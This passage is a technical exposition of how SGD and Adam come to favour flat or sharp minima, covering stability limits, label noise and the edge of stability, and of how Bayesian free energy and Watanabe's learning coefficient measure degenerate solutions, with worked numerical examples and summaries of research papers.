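Suppose the weights are a distance δ from the bottom of a valley with curvature h. The gradient is hδ, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the distance to (1 − ηh)δ. If η is 0.1, a curvature of 15 halves the distance at each step, while a curvature of 25 makes it grow by half. Gradient descent can settle only where the largest curvature is at most 2/η.

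In the two-weight model, gradient descent can therefore stay near a = 10, b = 0.1 only if η is below about 0.02. If it starts at a = 10, b = 0.101 with η = 0.03, the weights jump back and forth across the curve with growing error, and the loss climbs above 400. Each step also multiplies the imbalance between the weights, a² − b², by exactly 1 − η²r², where r = ab − 1 is the error. As the imbalance shrinks, the valley becomes less steep, and the weights settle where the trace is about 7.9, far below the limit of 67 for this learning rate.

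Minibatches add another condition. In 2018, Wu, Ma and E, in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, analysed a valley whose curvature differs between training examples, with mean h and standard deviation s. When training uses one random example at a time, each step multiplies the mean squared distance from the bottom by

(1 − ηh)² + η²s².

This can stay at or below 1 only if s is at most 1/η. For minibatches of B examples, where B is much smaller than the size of the training set, the limit is about √B/η.

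They illustrate this with two minima that both have a mean curvature of 2. At one minimum, the curvature is 2 on both training examples. At the other, it is 0.2 on one example and 3.8 on the other. Full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.7 can settle at either. But at the uneven minimum, each SGD step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 0.86 or −1.66, depending on which example it draws, so SGD leaves and settles at the even one. The two minima are equally sharp by mean curvature, so the difference in curvature between examples is the reason SGD leaves the uneven one.

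Wu and colleagues also tested the condition on a network that classifies pictures of clothing. Full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.1 found a solution where s was 45.2. When they switched to SGD at the same learning rate, the weights escaped with batches of one and four, for which the limits on s are 10 and 20. In a version with 200 extra, randomly labelled pictures, s was 51.7 and the weights stayed at the solution with batches of 100, for which the limit is 100. On the clean data, escaping with batches of one raised accuracy on new pictures only slightly, from 80.0 to 80.7 percent.

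Smaller batches also gave solutions with a lower largest curvature, as Keskar and colleagues had found with their own measure. The limit on s led to this only because s and the largest curvature were roughly proportional in the networks that Wu and colleagues trained. They had no theory to explain that relationship.

### Sharpening up to the limit

The instability limit rules out solutions with curvature above 2/η, but it doesn't push training far below that value. Wu and colleagues measured the largest curvature of solutions that full-batch gradient descent found on 1,000 training images:

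| Learning rate η | Limit 2/η | Clothing pictures | Aeroplanes and cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | training diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | training diverged |

Gradient descent with a small learning rate usually ends at a solution almost as sharp as stable training allows, even though larger learning rates find flatter ones.

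Cohen and colleagues (2021) later tracked the curvature during training, as recounted in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). In full-batch training, the largest curvature tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, which is called progressive sharpening. It then stays near that value for much of the remaining training, in a regime Cohen and colleagues called the edge of stability. The loss no longer falls at every step, but it keeps falling over longer periods.

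The two-weight model suggests why training doesn't diverge at the edge of stability. Overshooting moves the weights towards a less steep part of the valley, which makes the next steps more stable. The model doesn't explain why larger networks sharpen, but they also sharpen when trained without minibatches, so the noise in SGD can't be the only cause.

A large learning rate can therefore produce a flat solution by keeping curvature below a low limit, even if training would otherwise have moved somewhere sharper. This is a weaker preference than a pull towards the flattest solution available.

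### Escape over a barrier

Noise can occasionally carry the weights out of a valley even when the valley is stable. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, argue that the noise in SGD is well suited to moving the weights out because it is strongest in the steepest directions. Suppose the loss is a negative log-probability, the model's predicted probabilities match the data, and each batch of B examples is a small part of the training set. Then, near a minimum, the variance of the minibatch gradient along a direction of curvature h is about h/B.

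We can work out how far this noise spreads the weights. Each step multiplies the variance of their position by (1 − ηh)² and adds η²h/B. If ηh is small, the two effects balance at a variance of about η/2B, whatever the curvature. The weights wander equally far in steep and gentle directions, so they climb higher in the steep ones. If the noise stays the same all the way up the wall, the density of weights at a height ΔL, relative to the density at the bottom, is roughly

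exp(−2BΔL/ηh).

With η = 0.1, batches of ten and a rim 0.1 above the bottom, doubling h from 2 to 4 makes this relative density about 150 times greater. Noise of equal strength in all directions would raise the loss by the same amount on average whatever the curvature, so it wouldn't have this bias.

The calculation omits several things, including how the noise changes along the way and how many exits a valley has. More seriously, if the network fits every example exactly at the bottom of a valley, the noise disappears there because every example's gradient is zero. Weights that have converged to such a point can leave only if that point is unstable, as in the experiment with clothing pictures. Barriers may also matter less than the image of separate valleys suggests, since researchers have often found low-loss paths between the solutions of different training runs.

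### Slow drift along zero-loss solutions

When solutions form a connected set, the weights can move between them without crossing a barrier. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) states that SGD takes on the order of 1/η steps to reach such a set and then drifts along it for about 1/η² steps. With a learning rate η of 0.01, the drift takes roughly a hundred times as long as the initial descent.

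To find which way the weights drift, we can look for a loss whose smooth, continuous descent would follow the same average path as SGD. For small learning rates, this effective loss is

L(w) + (η/4) · E‖∇L_B(w)‖²,

where L_B is the loss on a minibatch B, and E is the average over minibatches. The extra term is a quarter of the learning rate times the mean squared minibatch gradient.

The factor of a quarter comes from the length of the steps. Continuous descent follows the slope as it changes, whereas a discrete step keeps the slope it started with. After a time η, the two are ½η²H∇L apart, where H is the Hessian. Since ½H∇L is the gradient of ¼‖∇L‖², adding (η/4)‖∇L‖² to the loss makes the two paths agree up to terms of order η². The same calculation for a whole pass through the minibatches, averaged over their possible orders, gives the formula above.

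On a set of minima, L is constant and the full gradient is zero, so only the fluctuations of the minibatch gradients can move the weights. Full-batch gradient descent has no such fluctuations, so it stops at whichever minimum it reaches. SGD also stops if the network fits every example exactly.

Noise in the labels keeps the gradients fluctuating. Suppose the network has one output f(w), the loss is half the squared error, and every label carries fresh random noise ε with variance σ². Once the network fits the noiseless targets, an example's gradient is −ε∇f, and its mean square is σ² times the average of ‖∇f‖². The trace of the Hessian at such a point is also the average of ‖∇f‖². For batches of size B, the effective loss along the set is therefore a constant plus

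(ησ²/4B) · tr H.

So label noise turns the penalty on gradient fluctuations into a penalty on the Hessian trace.

In the two-weight model, we can calculate the drift exactly. If we add noise ε to the target of 1, the error r becomes ab − 1 − ε. Each step still multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by 1 − η²r², but noise now keeps r away from zero even on the curve ab = 1. The weights therefore move towards a = b = 1, where the trace is lowest, at 2. With η = 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 0.5, each step removes about 1/40,000 of the imbalance, or somewhat more where the valley is very steep. Halving the imbalance takes up to 28,000 steps. Without noise, an error in ab near a = b = 1 shrinks a hundredfold in about 230 steps.

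Li and colleagues trace how the theory developed. Blanc and colleagues (2020) proved that, with squared error and label noise, SGD leaves a point on the set unless the Hessian trace is at a local minimum there. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) extended the result to a wider class of losses and to SGD with momentum. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) were the first to follow the drift for the full 1/η² steps, and they allowed other kinds of gradient noise.

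### When labels are noisier on some outputs

The argument that label noise leads SGD to flat minima assumed a network with a single output. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) show in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* that this argument can fail when a network has several outputs and some have noisier labels than others. They argue that, among equally good solutions, SGD minimises the fluctuation of the gradient, so it favours flat minima only when the gradient also fluctuates least there.

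Xu and colleagues study a deep linear network, whose layers multiply the signal by matrices. The training labels come from a linear rule with added noise. Enlarging one layer and shrinking another can leave the network's output unchanged, so perfect fits can be arbitrarily sharp. The researchers take the effective loss as given and find its exact minimum as the learning rate approaches zero, rather than following SGD step by step.

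Let T be the Hessian trace at a perfect fit and S the mean squared gradient on a single example. Both are sums of the squared sensitivities of the outputs to the weights, but S weights each output by its noise variance. S therefore lies between T times the smallest noise variance and T times the largest. If all outputs have equal, uncorrelated noise, S is proportional to T, so minimising one minimises the other. But S can fall while T rises if the variances are very different.

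For example, take a two-layer network that should copy two independent inputs, each with variance 1, to two outputs. Let the label noise on one output have standard deviation 1. Their model then gives:

| Noise on the other output | S at the flattest fit | Lowest possible S | T at the flattest fit | T at the fit with lowest S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.04 | 3.13 | 8.0 | 18.7 |
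| 0.01 | 4.00 | 2.86 | 8.0 | 145.7 |

In the middle row, the gradient fluctuations fall by 23 percent, but the trace more than doubles. Both changes come from rebalancing the weights that serve the quiet output, with the last-layer weight rising from 1 to 2.67 and the first-layer weight falling to 0.375. The large last-layer weight adds little fluctuation because the quiet output sends little noise back through it. The small first-layer weight weakens the signal in the middle of the network, which reduces the fluctuations because the noisy output's errors change the last layer in proportion to that signal.

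More generally, if κ is the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest, the trace is at least proportional to √κ and at most proportional to κ. The chosen solution is the flattest only when the noise is equal across outputs. This is consistent with the earlier proofs. Xu and colleagues point out that the earlier work on label noise allowed only one output, and a network with one output can't have unequal noise.

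In this model, the final trace doesn't depend on where training starts, so sharpness rises if the network starts flatter than its final solution and falls if it starts sharper. A rise in sharpness during training therefore doesn't show whether SGD prefers sharp solutions, because any network needs some curvature to fit the task. To isolate SGD's preference, we have to compare the final trace with the lowest trace among equally good fits.

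#### The tests

Xu and colleagues first trained three-layer linear networks with two outputs. With equal label noise on both outputs, the trace converged to the predicted minimum, about 9.5 by their formula. With noise of standard deviation 10 on one output and 0.1 on the other, the trace rose, and the formula gives an eventual value of about 258. The sharpening stopped when they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training. This distinguishes the effect from the progressive sharpening that Cohen and colleagues described, which occurs in full-batch training.

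They then tried nonlinear networks:

- A ReLU network with four hidden units learned to imitate one with 100. The label noise was 3 on both outputs in one condition, and 3 and 0.03 in the other.
- A ReLU network with 128 hidden units classified handwritten digits. The researchers added noise of 10 to the labels of all ten classes, or of 10 to five classes and 1 to the rest.
- A small transformer, with one attention layer and eight outputs, learned to imitate another. The noise was 4 on every output, or 4 on one and 0.04 on the other seven.

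In all three, unequal noise led to sharper solutions. Xu and colleagues found the same in recurrent networks, and with both squared error and the cross-entropy loss common in classification. Sharpness increased with the noise ratio but levelled off when the ratio was very large. They attribute the levelling off to training runs that were too short to reach the sharpest solutions.

These tests support the direction of the effect outside linear networks, but the researchers made the noise unequal by lowering it on some outputs, which also reduced the total noise. Only the ratio matters in the linear theory, but in a nonlinear network, less total noise could also weaken or slow the pull towards flat solutions. Keeping the total constant would separate this effect from that of the ratio. The networks were also tiny, and a student with four hidden units generally can't match a teacher with 100,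 so some of its errors were not label noise.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the effect might help explain sharpening in language models. Words such as "the" are often easy to predict from context, while nouns and verbs are harder, so the labels are much noisier for some words than others. They didn't test this on a language model. Their theory also assumes a small learning rate and can't describe the edge of stability. They acknowledge that very large learning rates might suppress the preference for sharp solutions.

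### Adam and language models

Developers usually train large language models with Adam or a variant of it, not plain SGD. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. Li and colleagues prove that, under label noise, Adam's slow drift reduces the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, while SGD's reduces the sum of the entries themselves.

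The square roots appear because label noise makes the typical size of the gradient for weight i proportional to √H_ii. Adam divides the pull towards a smaller H_ii by this size, and the result is proportional to the pull towards a smaller √H_ii.

In the two-weight model, Adam's measure is |a| + |b|. It falls from 10.1 at a = 10, b = 0.1 to 2 at a = b = 1, so Adam also favours balance. But the two optimisers can rank solutions differently. Suppose one solution has a single diagonal entry of 100 and zeros elsewhere, and another has 100 entries of 1. Both have a trace of 100, so SGD has no preference between them. Adam favours the first, because its measure is 10 there and 100 for the second.

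This preference for concentrated curvature can help when the true rule uses few inputs. In experiments on such a problem, Adam recovered the rule from less data than SGD needed, but it had no advantage in a matrix problem where the best solution was simple in a different way. Over shorter periods, Adam may move towards sharper solutions. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Cattaneo and colleagues, who argued that full-batch Adam does this when it averages squared gradients over a longer period than gradients, which is the usual setting.

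The theory of drift assumes that the weights are already close to a set of minima, but the weights of large language models usually aren't. Cai and colleagues examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of models with 43 million to 787 million weights. They consistently found some negative curvature, meaning the loss still curved downwards in some directions. After the early phase of training, this negative curvature was less than a tenth as large as the greatest positive curvature.

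To see whether training was at the edge of stability, they replaced the loss around each checkpoint with a quadratic approximation and added just enough curvature to cancel the negative part. They then simulated further training at different learning rates to find the lowest rate at which the weights diverged. At many checkpoints, this was close to the rate the run used. One simulation stayed stable at the run's rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate.

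With small batches, however, the simulations stayed stable at every learning rate tested, except early in training. Cai and colleagues had adjusted the learning rate and other settings for each batch size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise. Runs also left the edge when the learning rate fell far enough.

The edge of stability may look different with other optimisers. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, trained models of up to 1 billion weights with a simplified version of Muon, which evens out the strength of a gradient's different directions before each step. Their measure of sharpness still levelled off. In a simple quadratic valley, gradient descent stops lowering the loss at exactly the point where each step reverses the one before. Muon's steps, however, stopped lowering the loss on average while still far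 from exact reversal.

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, used a measure of sharpness that takes less computation. They took the direction of the next update and found the shortest step along it that would raise the loss. The shorter this step, the sharper the landscape in that direction. In OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights and the largest model in these studies, this sharpness fell early in training and then rose for the rest of it, while the learning rate was falling. They found smaller language models at the edge of stability, but didn't show that OLMo-2 was there.

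For Adam, the relevant curvature is measured after rescaling each weight by its typical gradient. With the common momentum setting of 0.9 and little weight decay, Kalra and colleagues put the limit on this curvature at about 38/η, where η is the learning rate. In their smaller models, the rescaled curvature stayed near this limit while the learning rate was constant, and it rose when the learning rate fell. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training can therefore leave a model sharper than it was halfway through.

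## Bayesian free energy and degenerate solutions

A Bayesian learner doesn't follow a noisy path through weight space. It spreads posterior probability over all possible weights at once, in proportion to φ(w) exp(−nL(w)), where φ is the prior density and n is the number of training examples. Adding this up over a region and taking minus the logarithm gives the region's free energy:

F = −ln ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw.

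The region with the lower free energy holds more of the posterior probability. A difference of 1 makes it about 2.7 times as probable as the other region, and a difference of 10 makes it about 22,000 times as probable. As with free fitness in evolution, a region can have low free energy because its parameters fit the data well or because it is large.

### Basins that curve in every direction

Suppose a region contains one minimum, with loss L₀, and the loss rises around it by ½ Σ h_i δ_i², with every curvature h_i above zero. If the prior is roughly constant across the basin, the integral splits into d bell-curve integrals, one for each direction, where d is the number of weights. The integral along direction i is √(2π/(n h_i)). Multiplying these together and taking minus the logarithm gives

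F = nL₀ + (d/2) ln n + ½ Σ ln h_i + a constant.

The constant depends on d and on the prior density at the minimum, but not on n.

The first term measures fit, and the others measure how small the basin's volume is. With 10,000 examples, each weight adds ½ ln 10,000, or about 4.6, to F because the plausible range of a weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. F depends on the logarithm of each curvature, so halving a curvature lowers F by about 0.35, whether it falls from 100 to 50 or from 0.01 to 0.005. The first change lowers the Hessian trace 10,000 times as much as the second.

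### When a curvature is zero

If any h_i is zero, the formula gives a free energy of minus infinity, but F can't be lower than nL₀ because the prior probabilities add up to 1. The formula fails because it treats the loss as quadratic at any distance from the minimum, so the loss never rises in a direction with zero curvature. The prior or the higher-order terms of the loss actually limit the basin's width. If the loss rises as w⁴ in that direction, for example, the direction adds ¼ ln n to F instead of ½ ln n.

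Very small curvatures cause the same problem. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on the minimum. A direction of curvature h then adds exactly ½ ln(1 + nh) to the free energy, while the quadratic formula gives ½ ln(nh). With 10,000 examples and a curvature of 1, both are about 4.6. With a curvature of one millionth, the formula gives −2.3, but the exact term is only 0.005 because the data barely narrow the range of plausible weights in that direction.

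Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) make a related objection in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They argue that Zhang and colleagues, who compared basins by energy and entropy, misapplied the quadratic approximation, because neural networks have degenerate solutions.

### Watanabe's formula

Sumio Watanabe solved this problem by measuring volume directly. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all the weights in a region whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

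V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so near-optimal weights are plentiful. If m is 1, halving the allowed excess loss divides the volume by 2^λ. As Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, λ is therefore the number of extra bits it takes to specify weights that are twice as close to the minimum loss.

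The factor exp(−nL) heavily discounts weights whose excess loss is much more than 1/n. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nL₀) × V(1/n), and taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

F = nL₀ + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

In an ordinary bowl, λ is d/2 and m is 1, which gives the (d/2) ln n term in the quadratic formula. λ can be much smaller in a degenerate basin.

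Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates this with the loss a²b² on the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1. The loss is zero whenever a or b is zero, so the solutions form a cross. The loss is at most ε wherever |ab| is at most √ε. Integrating over the square gives an area of

4√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

The power of ε is ½ and there is one factor of the logarithm, so λ = ½ and m = 2. The bowl a² + b² has an area of πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. These are the shares of the square that each leaves within the allowed loss:

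| Allowed loss ε | a²b² | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33% | 0.79% |
| 0.0001 | 5.6% | 0.0079% |
| 0.000001 | 0.79% | 0.000079% |

The logarithm comes from the area around the crossing. At the crossing, every second derivative is zero, so we can't use the Hessian to work out how the volume shrinks there.

The two-weight network from the last section, with loss ½(ab − 1)², shows how λ differs from other measures of flatness. Its solutions form a smooth curve with no crossing, so λ is ½ and m is 1 at every point. The Hessian trace is about 50 times as large at a = 10, b = 0.1 as at a = b = 1, so the band of near-optimal weights is about seven times narrower there. This changes the constant c but not λ. If the network's target were 0 instead of 1, the loss would be ½a²b² and the solutions would again form a cross.

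Lau and colleagues also prove that smooth, reversible changes of variables leave λ unchanged, which isn't true of the trace.

### Two basins and the amount of data

Now suppose that one basin has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 50, and a simpler one has a loss of 0.101 and a λ of 20. Leaving out the constants and setting both multiplicities to 1, their free energies are

0.100n + 50 ln n and 0.101n + 20 ln n.

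The first basin's better fit lowers its free energy by 0.001n relative to the second, while the second basin's greater simplicity lowers its free energy by 30 ln n relative to the first. These amounts are equal when n = 30,000 ln n, or about 386,000 examples. With fewer examples, the simpler basin holds more of the posterior, although it fits worse.

The switch is abrupt. With 380,000 examples, the odds are about 230 to 1 in favour of the simpler basin. With 390,000 they are 44 to 1 against it, and with 400,000 they are about 450,000 to 1 against it. Chen and colleagues call such a jump a Bayesian phase transition. It happens as the dataset grows, and is different from a sudden change during one training run on a fixed dataset.

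The omitted terms still matter because they include the effect of curvature, which λ does not measure. Suppose the complex basin's λ of 50 comes from 100 curved directions. Dividing each of those curvatures by four would lower the basin's free energy by ½ × 100 × ln 4, or about 69, and move the crossover down to about 310,000 examples.

The prior matters in the same way. λ is the same for every smooth prior that is positive near the solution, but the constant depends on the prior. A prior that favoured the complex basin by a million to one would lower the crossover only to about 371,000. But in a large network, a prior can favour one basin by far more than that. A Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight adds half the squared length of the weight vector to the free energy. If the simpler solution's squared length were greater by 200, the crossover would be at about 276,000.

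The crossover also depends on chance, because the formula uses the loss on a particular dataset. If the difference between the two solutions' losses varied from example to example with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total difference over 386,000 examples would have a standard deviation of about 62. This could easily move the crossover by tens of thousands of examples in either direction.

#### Phase transitions in a small network

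Chen and colleagues tested the theory on a network that squeezes six features into two dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. Its solutions assign each feature an arrow in the plane, and the tips of the arrows form regular polygons. The pentagons leave one feature out. The researchers calculated λ exactly for three solutions:

| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
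| Pentagon with a positive bias for the missing feature | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

For the hexagon and the plain pentagon, λ is half the number of directions that affect the loss. The network has 18 parameters. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions and a λ of 8.5. The pentagon can also rotate without changing the loss, and the missing feature's two weights and bias can vary freely, which leaves 14 directions and a λ of 7.

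The leading terms therefore predict that the posterior favours the plain pentagon when data are scarce and the hexagon when they are plentiful. It should never favour the pentagon with a positive bias over the hexagon, because that pentagon has the same λ as the hexagon and a higher loss. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at different amounts of data, they found the main transition that the theory predicted. The exact timing is harder to predict. With 1,000 examples, the difference in λ between the plain pentagon and the hexagon contributes only 1.5 × ln 1,000, or about 10, to the difference in free energy, so constants of a few units could shift the transition considerably.

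### Estimating λ in a trained network

Calculating λ exactly requires techniques from algebraic geometry that are feasible only for small or specially structured models. For other networks, Lau and colleagues introduced a way to estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is λ for the neighbourhood of one solution w*.

Their method starts at the trained weights and makes many small random moves. At each step, three things act on the weights: a weakened pull down the loss gradient, a spring that draws them back towards w*, and random noise. This is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), and if it works properly, it visits weights with a density proportional to

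exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

Here β is usually 1/ln n, which reduces the influence of the data, and γ is the strength of the spring. The estimate is nβ times the amount by which the average loss of the visited weights exceeds the loss at w*. With 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086, so an average excess of 0.02 gives an estimate of about 22.

This works because, if we ignore the spring, the positions visited along a direction of curvature h have variance 1/(nβh). Their average excess loss is ½h times this, or 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives ½. Every curved direction therefore adds ½, however sharp it is, and a completely flat direction adds nothing. For an ordinary bowl, the total is d/2, which is the correct value.

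#### What the spring does to the estimate

With the spring, a direction of curvature h adds

½ × nβh/(nβh + γ).

If h is 0.01 and n is 10,000, the direction adds 0.46 to the estimate when γ is 1, but only 0.05 when γ is 100. The practical estimate is therefore a soft count of the directions whose curvature is well above γ/(nβ), and two researchers who choose different values of γ could get different estimates for the same network.

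*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) found such a dependence in practice. It estimated the LLC of one trained model repeatedly, changing only the sampler, and found a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate. It concluded that estimates are hard to compare with theoretical values, and that comparing them with each other requires using the same settings throughout.

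There is no obviously correct γ. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the sampler has to move far enough to cover the whole basin but not so far that it enters neighbouring ones. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also used step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 across five experiments, because the sampler needed tuning to remain numerically stable.

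#### Other assumptions

The method assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss on the whole data distribution. Researchers know only the training loss, so they use weights that minimise it and reuse the same data for the estimate. Lau and colleagues saw no harm from this in their experiments. A bigger problem is that training often stops before reaching any minimum. The language-model checkpoints in the last section, for example, still had directions of negative curvature. If the sampler finds weights with a lower loss in those directions, the estimate falls and can become negative.

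We also have no proof that the sampler reaches the right distribution. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the usual proofs require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly far from the solution. This condition fails even in deep linear networks, where the loss with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N.

#### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks are useful for testing the estimates because λ can be calculated exactly for them. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers, using networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights for the most degenerate solutions. For typical, less degenerate solutions, they used networks with up to about 10,000 weights, since the exact calculation is too slow for larger ones.

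Every sampler could get the average right at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs failed at the step sizes where it was accurate. Two versions that adjust the step for each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked networks correctly by λ. Correct ranking matters because researchers usually care more about whether λ rises or falls than about its exact value.

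The errors also depended on the kind of solution. Plain SGLD's estimates were too low at the most degenerate solutions but accurate at typical ones. Estimates from the two adjusted versions were too high at typical solutions, though they varied less. The theory relies on comparing solutions that differ in degeneracy, and a sampler's bias could therefore distort that comparison.

One of the adjusted versions, which borrows its scaling from the optimiser RMSProp, has failures that are easier to notice. When its step size is too large, it returns absurd values or none, whereas plain SGLD can return plausible but wrong ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland saw the same pattern in a small four-layer language model, though the true λ there is unknown. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also found the RMSProp version better, and used deep linear networks with known λ to choose its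 sampler settings. This calibration is sensible, but settings that work for linear networks may not suit networks with other kinds of degeneracy.

Samples from around the trained weights can be useful even when we can't check λ itself. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 15 million weights to generate grids in which a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. From samples around its checkpoints, they predicted that it would learn this rule more easily from sparser grids. When they retrained it on mixtures with a larger share of sparse grids, it learned the rule faster.

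### Is the formula relevant at realistic sizes?

λ describes what happens as the allowed loss shrinks to zero, but a real dataset is finite. Suppose a network has a million directions, each with a curvature of one millionth. None is exactly flat, so λ is 500,000. With 10,000 examples and the bell-curve prior from earlier, though, these directions add only about 5,000 to the free energy. The term λ ln n would be about 4.6 million, with an enormous negative constant to cancel most of it. The formula is still correct as n goes to infinity, but λ alone tells us almost nothing about the posterior at this n.

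The ln ln n term can also matter. For a²b² with 10,000 examples, λ ln n is 4.6 and ln ln n is 2.2, nearly half as much.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids some of these problems by estimating the volume around a solution rather than how fast that volume shrinks. The estimate therefore includes the constant that λ leaves out. The authors also say that their method works far from a minimum and needs only a few samples, while SGLD needs many passes through the data to settle. But users of the method still have to choose how much the network's behaviour is allowed to change.

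If the network can't represent the true distribution exactly, two solutions might have the same expected loss but make different predictions. On a finite dataset, their total losses would then differ by a random amount that grows as √n. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 per example, this comes to about 100 over a million examples, whereas a difference of 1 in λ changes the free energy by only about 14, so the simpler solution could easily have the higher free energy. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) studies this case and finds that the free energy has a term missing from Watanabe's formula.

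### Does a low λ explain generalisation?

If a Bayesian learner makes each prediction by averaging over its whole posterior, a smaller λ means a lower expected loss on new examples, for a given lowest possible loss. The learner's free energy F(n) is its total loss from predicting the n examples one at a time, each from those before it, so its expected loss on the next example is F(n + 1) − F(n). The λ ln n term in F(n) contributes λ ln((n + 1)/n), or about λ/n, to this difference. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) uses this argument to show that the learner's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by about λ/n. With 10,000 examples, this excess is 0.005 if λ is 50, compared with 0.05 for an ordinary model with 1,000 weights.

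The result doesn't cover the usual case, in which a trained network predicts with a single setting of its weights. λ also doesn't determine how far performance on the training data overstates performance on new data. Plummer (2026), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, explains that this gap is about 2ν/n, where ν measures how much the posterior's predictions fluctuate. In ordinary models λ and ν are both d/2, but in degenerate ones they can differ.

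Lau and colleagues found that training an image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum lowered the estimated λ and raised accuracy on new images. Because the training settings changed both, the lower λ needn't have caused the higher accuracy.

Another argument links λ to the length of the shortest description of the data. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) considers an idealised predictor that averages over all computer programs, giving shorter ones more weight. It proves that the predictor's code length for the data is at most Watanabe's expression plus a bounded remainder. This is only an upper bound, so a low λ guarantees a fairly short description, but a high λ doesn't rule one out, because the data might have a short description that the network's architecture can't express well.

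Even for a Bayesian learner, all these results concern new examples from the same distribution as the training data. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) study transformers that judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. A network can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by checking only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The two rules give different answers for a string such as ")(".

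When two solutions fit equally well, the posterior odds in favor of the one with lower λ are roughly n raised to the difference in λ. With 10,000 examples, a rule whose λ is lower by 1 is about 10,000 times as probable, even if the developers wanted the other one. Changing the training data can change these odds, because λ depends on the data distribution. Wang and Murfet reweighted the examples to raise the λ of the unwanted rule, and more of the retrained networks learned the other one. They used ordinary gradient training, and they acknowledge that its agreement with the Bayesian posterior is still a hypothesis.

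## Whether gradient training follows the Bayesian preference

A training run starts at one random point, takes a finite number of steps and ends at one setting of the weights, whereas a posterior covers the whole of weight space. SGD may never reach a degenerate region, even one that holds nearly all the posterior probability, because a region's probability doesn't depend on whether a downhill path leads there.

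The posterior also changes only as the dataset grows, whereas a typical training run goes over the same data repeatedly. We therefore need a further argument to apply a theorem about free energy to SGD.

### Random motion that samples the posterior

Langevin dynamics, the method behind the samplers that estimate λ, reproduces the posterior if it runs for long enough. Its random kicks have the same average size in every direction. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that when the kicks are the right size, the chance of finding the weights in a particular valley is proportional to that valley's posterior probability.

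When the minibatch noise in SGD is proportional to curvature, it spreads the weights equally far in every direction, with a variance of about η/(2B) for learning rate η and batch size B. The variance of the Bayesian posterior depends on the direction, and is 1/(nh) for curvature h and n training examples. With η = 0.1, batches of ten and 10,000 examples, SGD's variance is 0.005 in every direction, while the posterior variance is 0.0001 where the curvature is 1 and 0.1 where it is 0.001. SGD therefore spreads the weights more than the posterior does in steep directions and less in gentle ones. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate can approximate a posterior, but how close the approximation is depends on how SGD's settings are tuned.

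Even with the right noise, training can take far too long to sample the posterior. With 10,000 examples, if the average loss on the rim of a valley is 0.01 higher than at the bottom, the posterior density on the rim is e^(−100) times the density at the bottom. A Langevin sampler would almost never cross that rim in a training run of realistic length, so its final position would depend mostly on where it started.

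### A walk along the zero-loss set

If the solutions form a connected set, the weights can move from less degenerate solutions to more degenerate ones without crossing a barrier. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gives the best theoretical reason so far to expect them to do so. He studies the equation

dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB,

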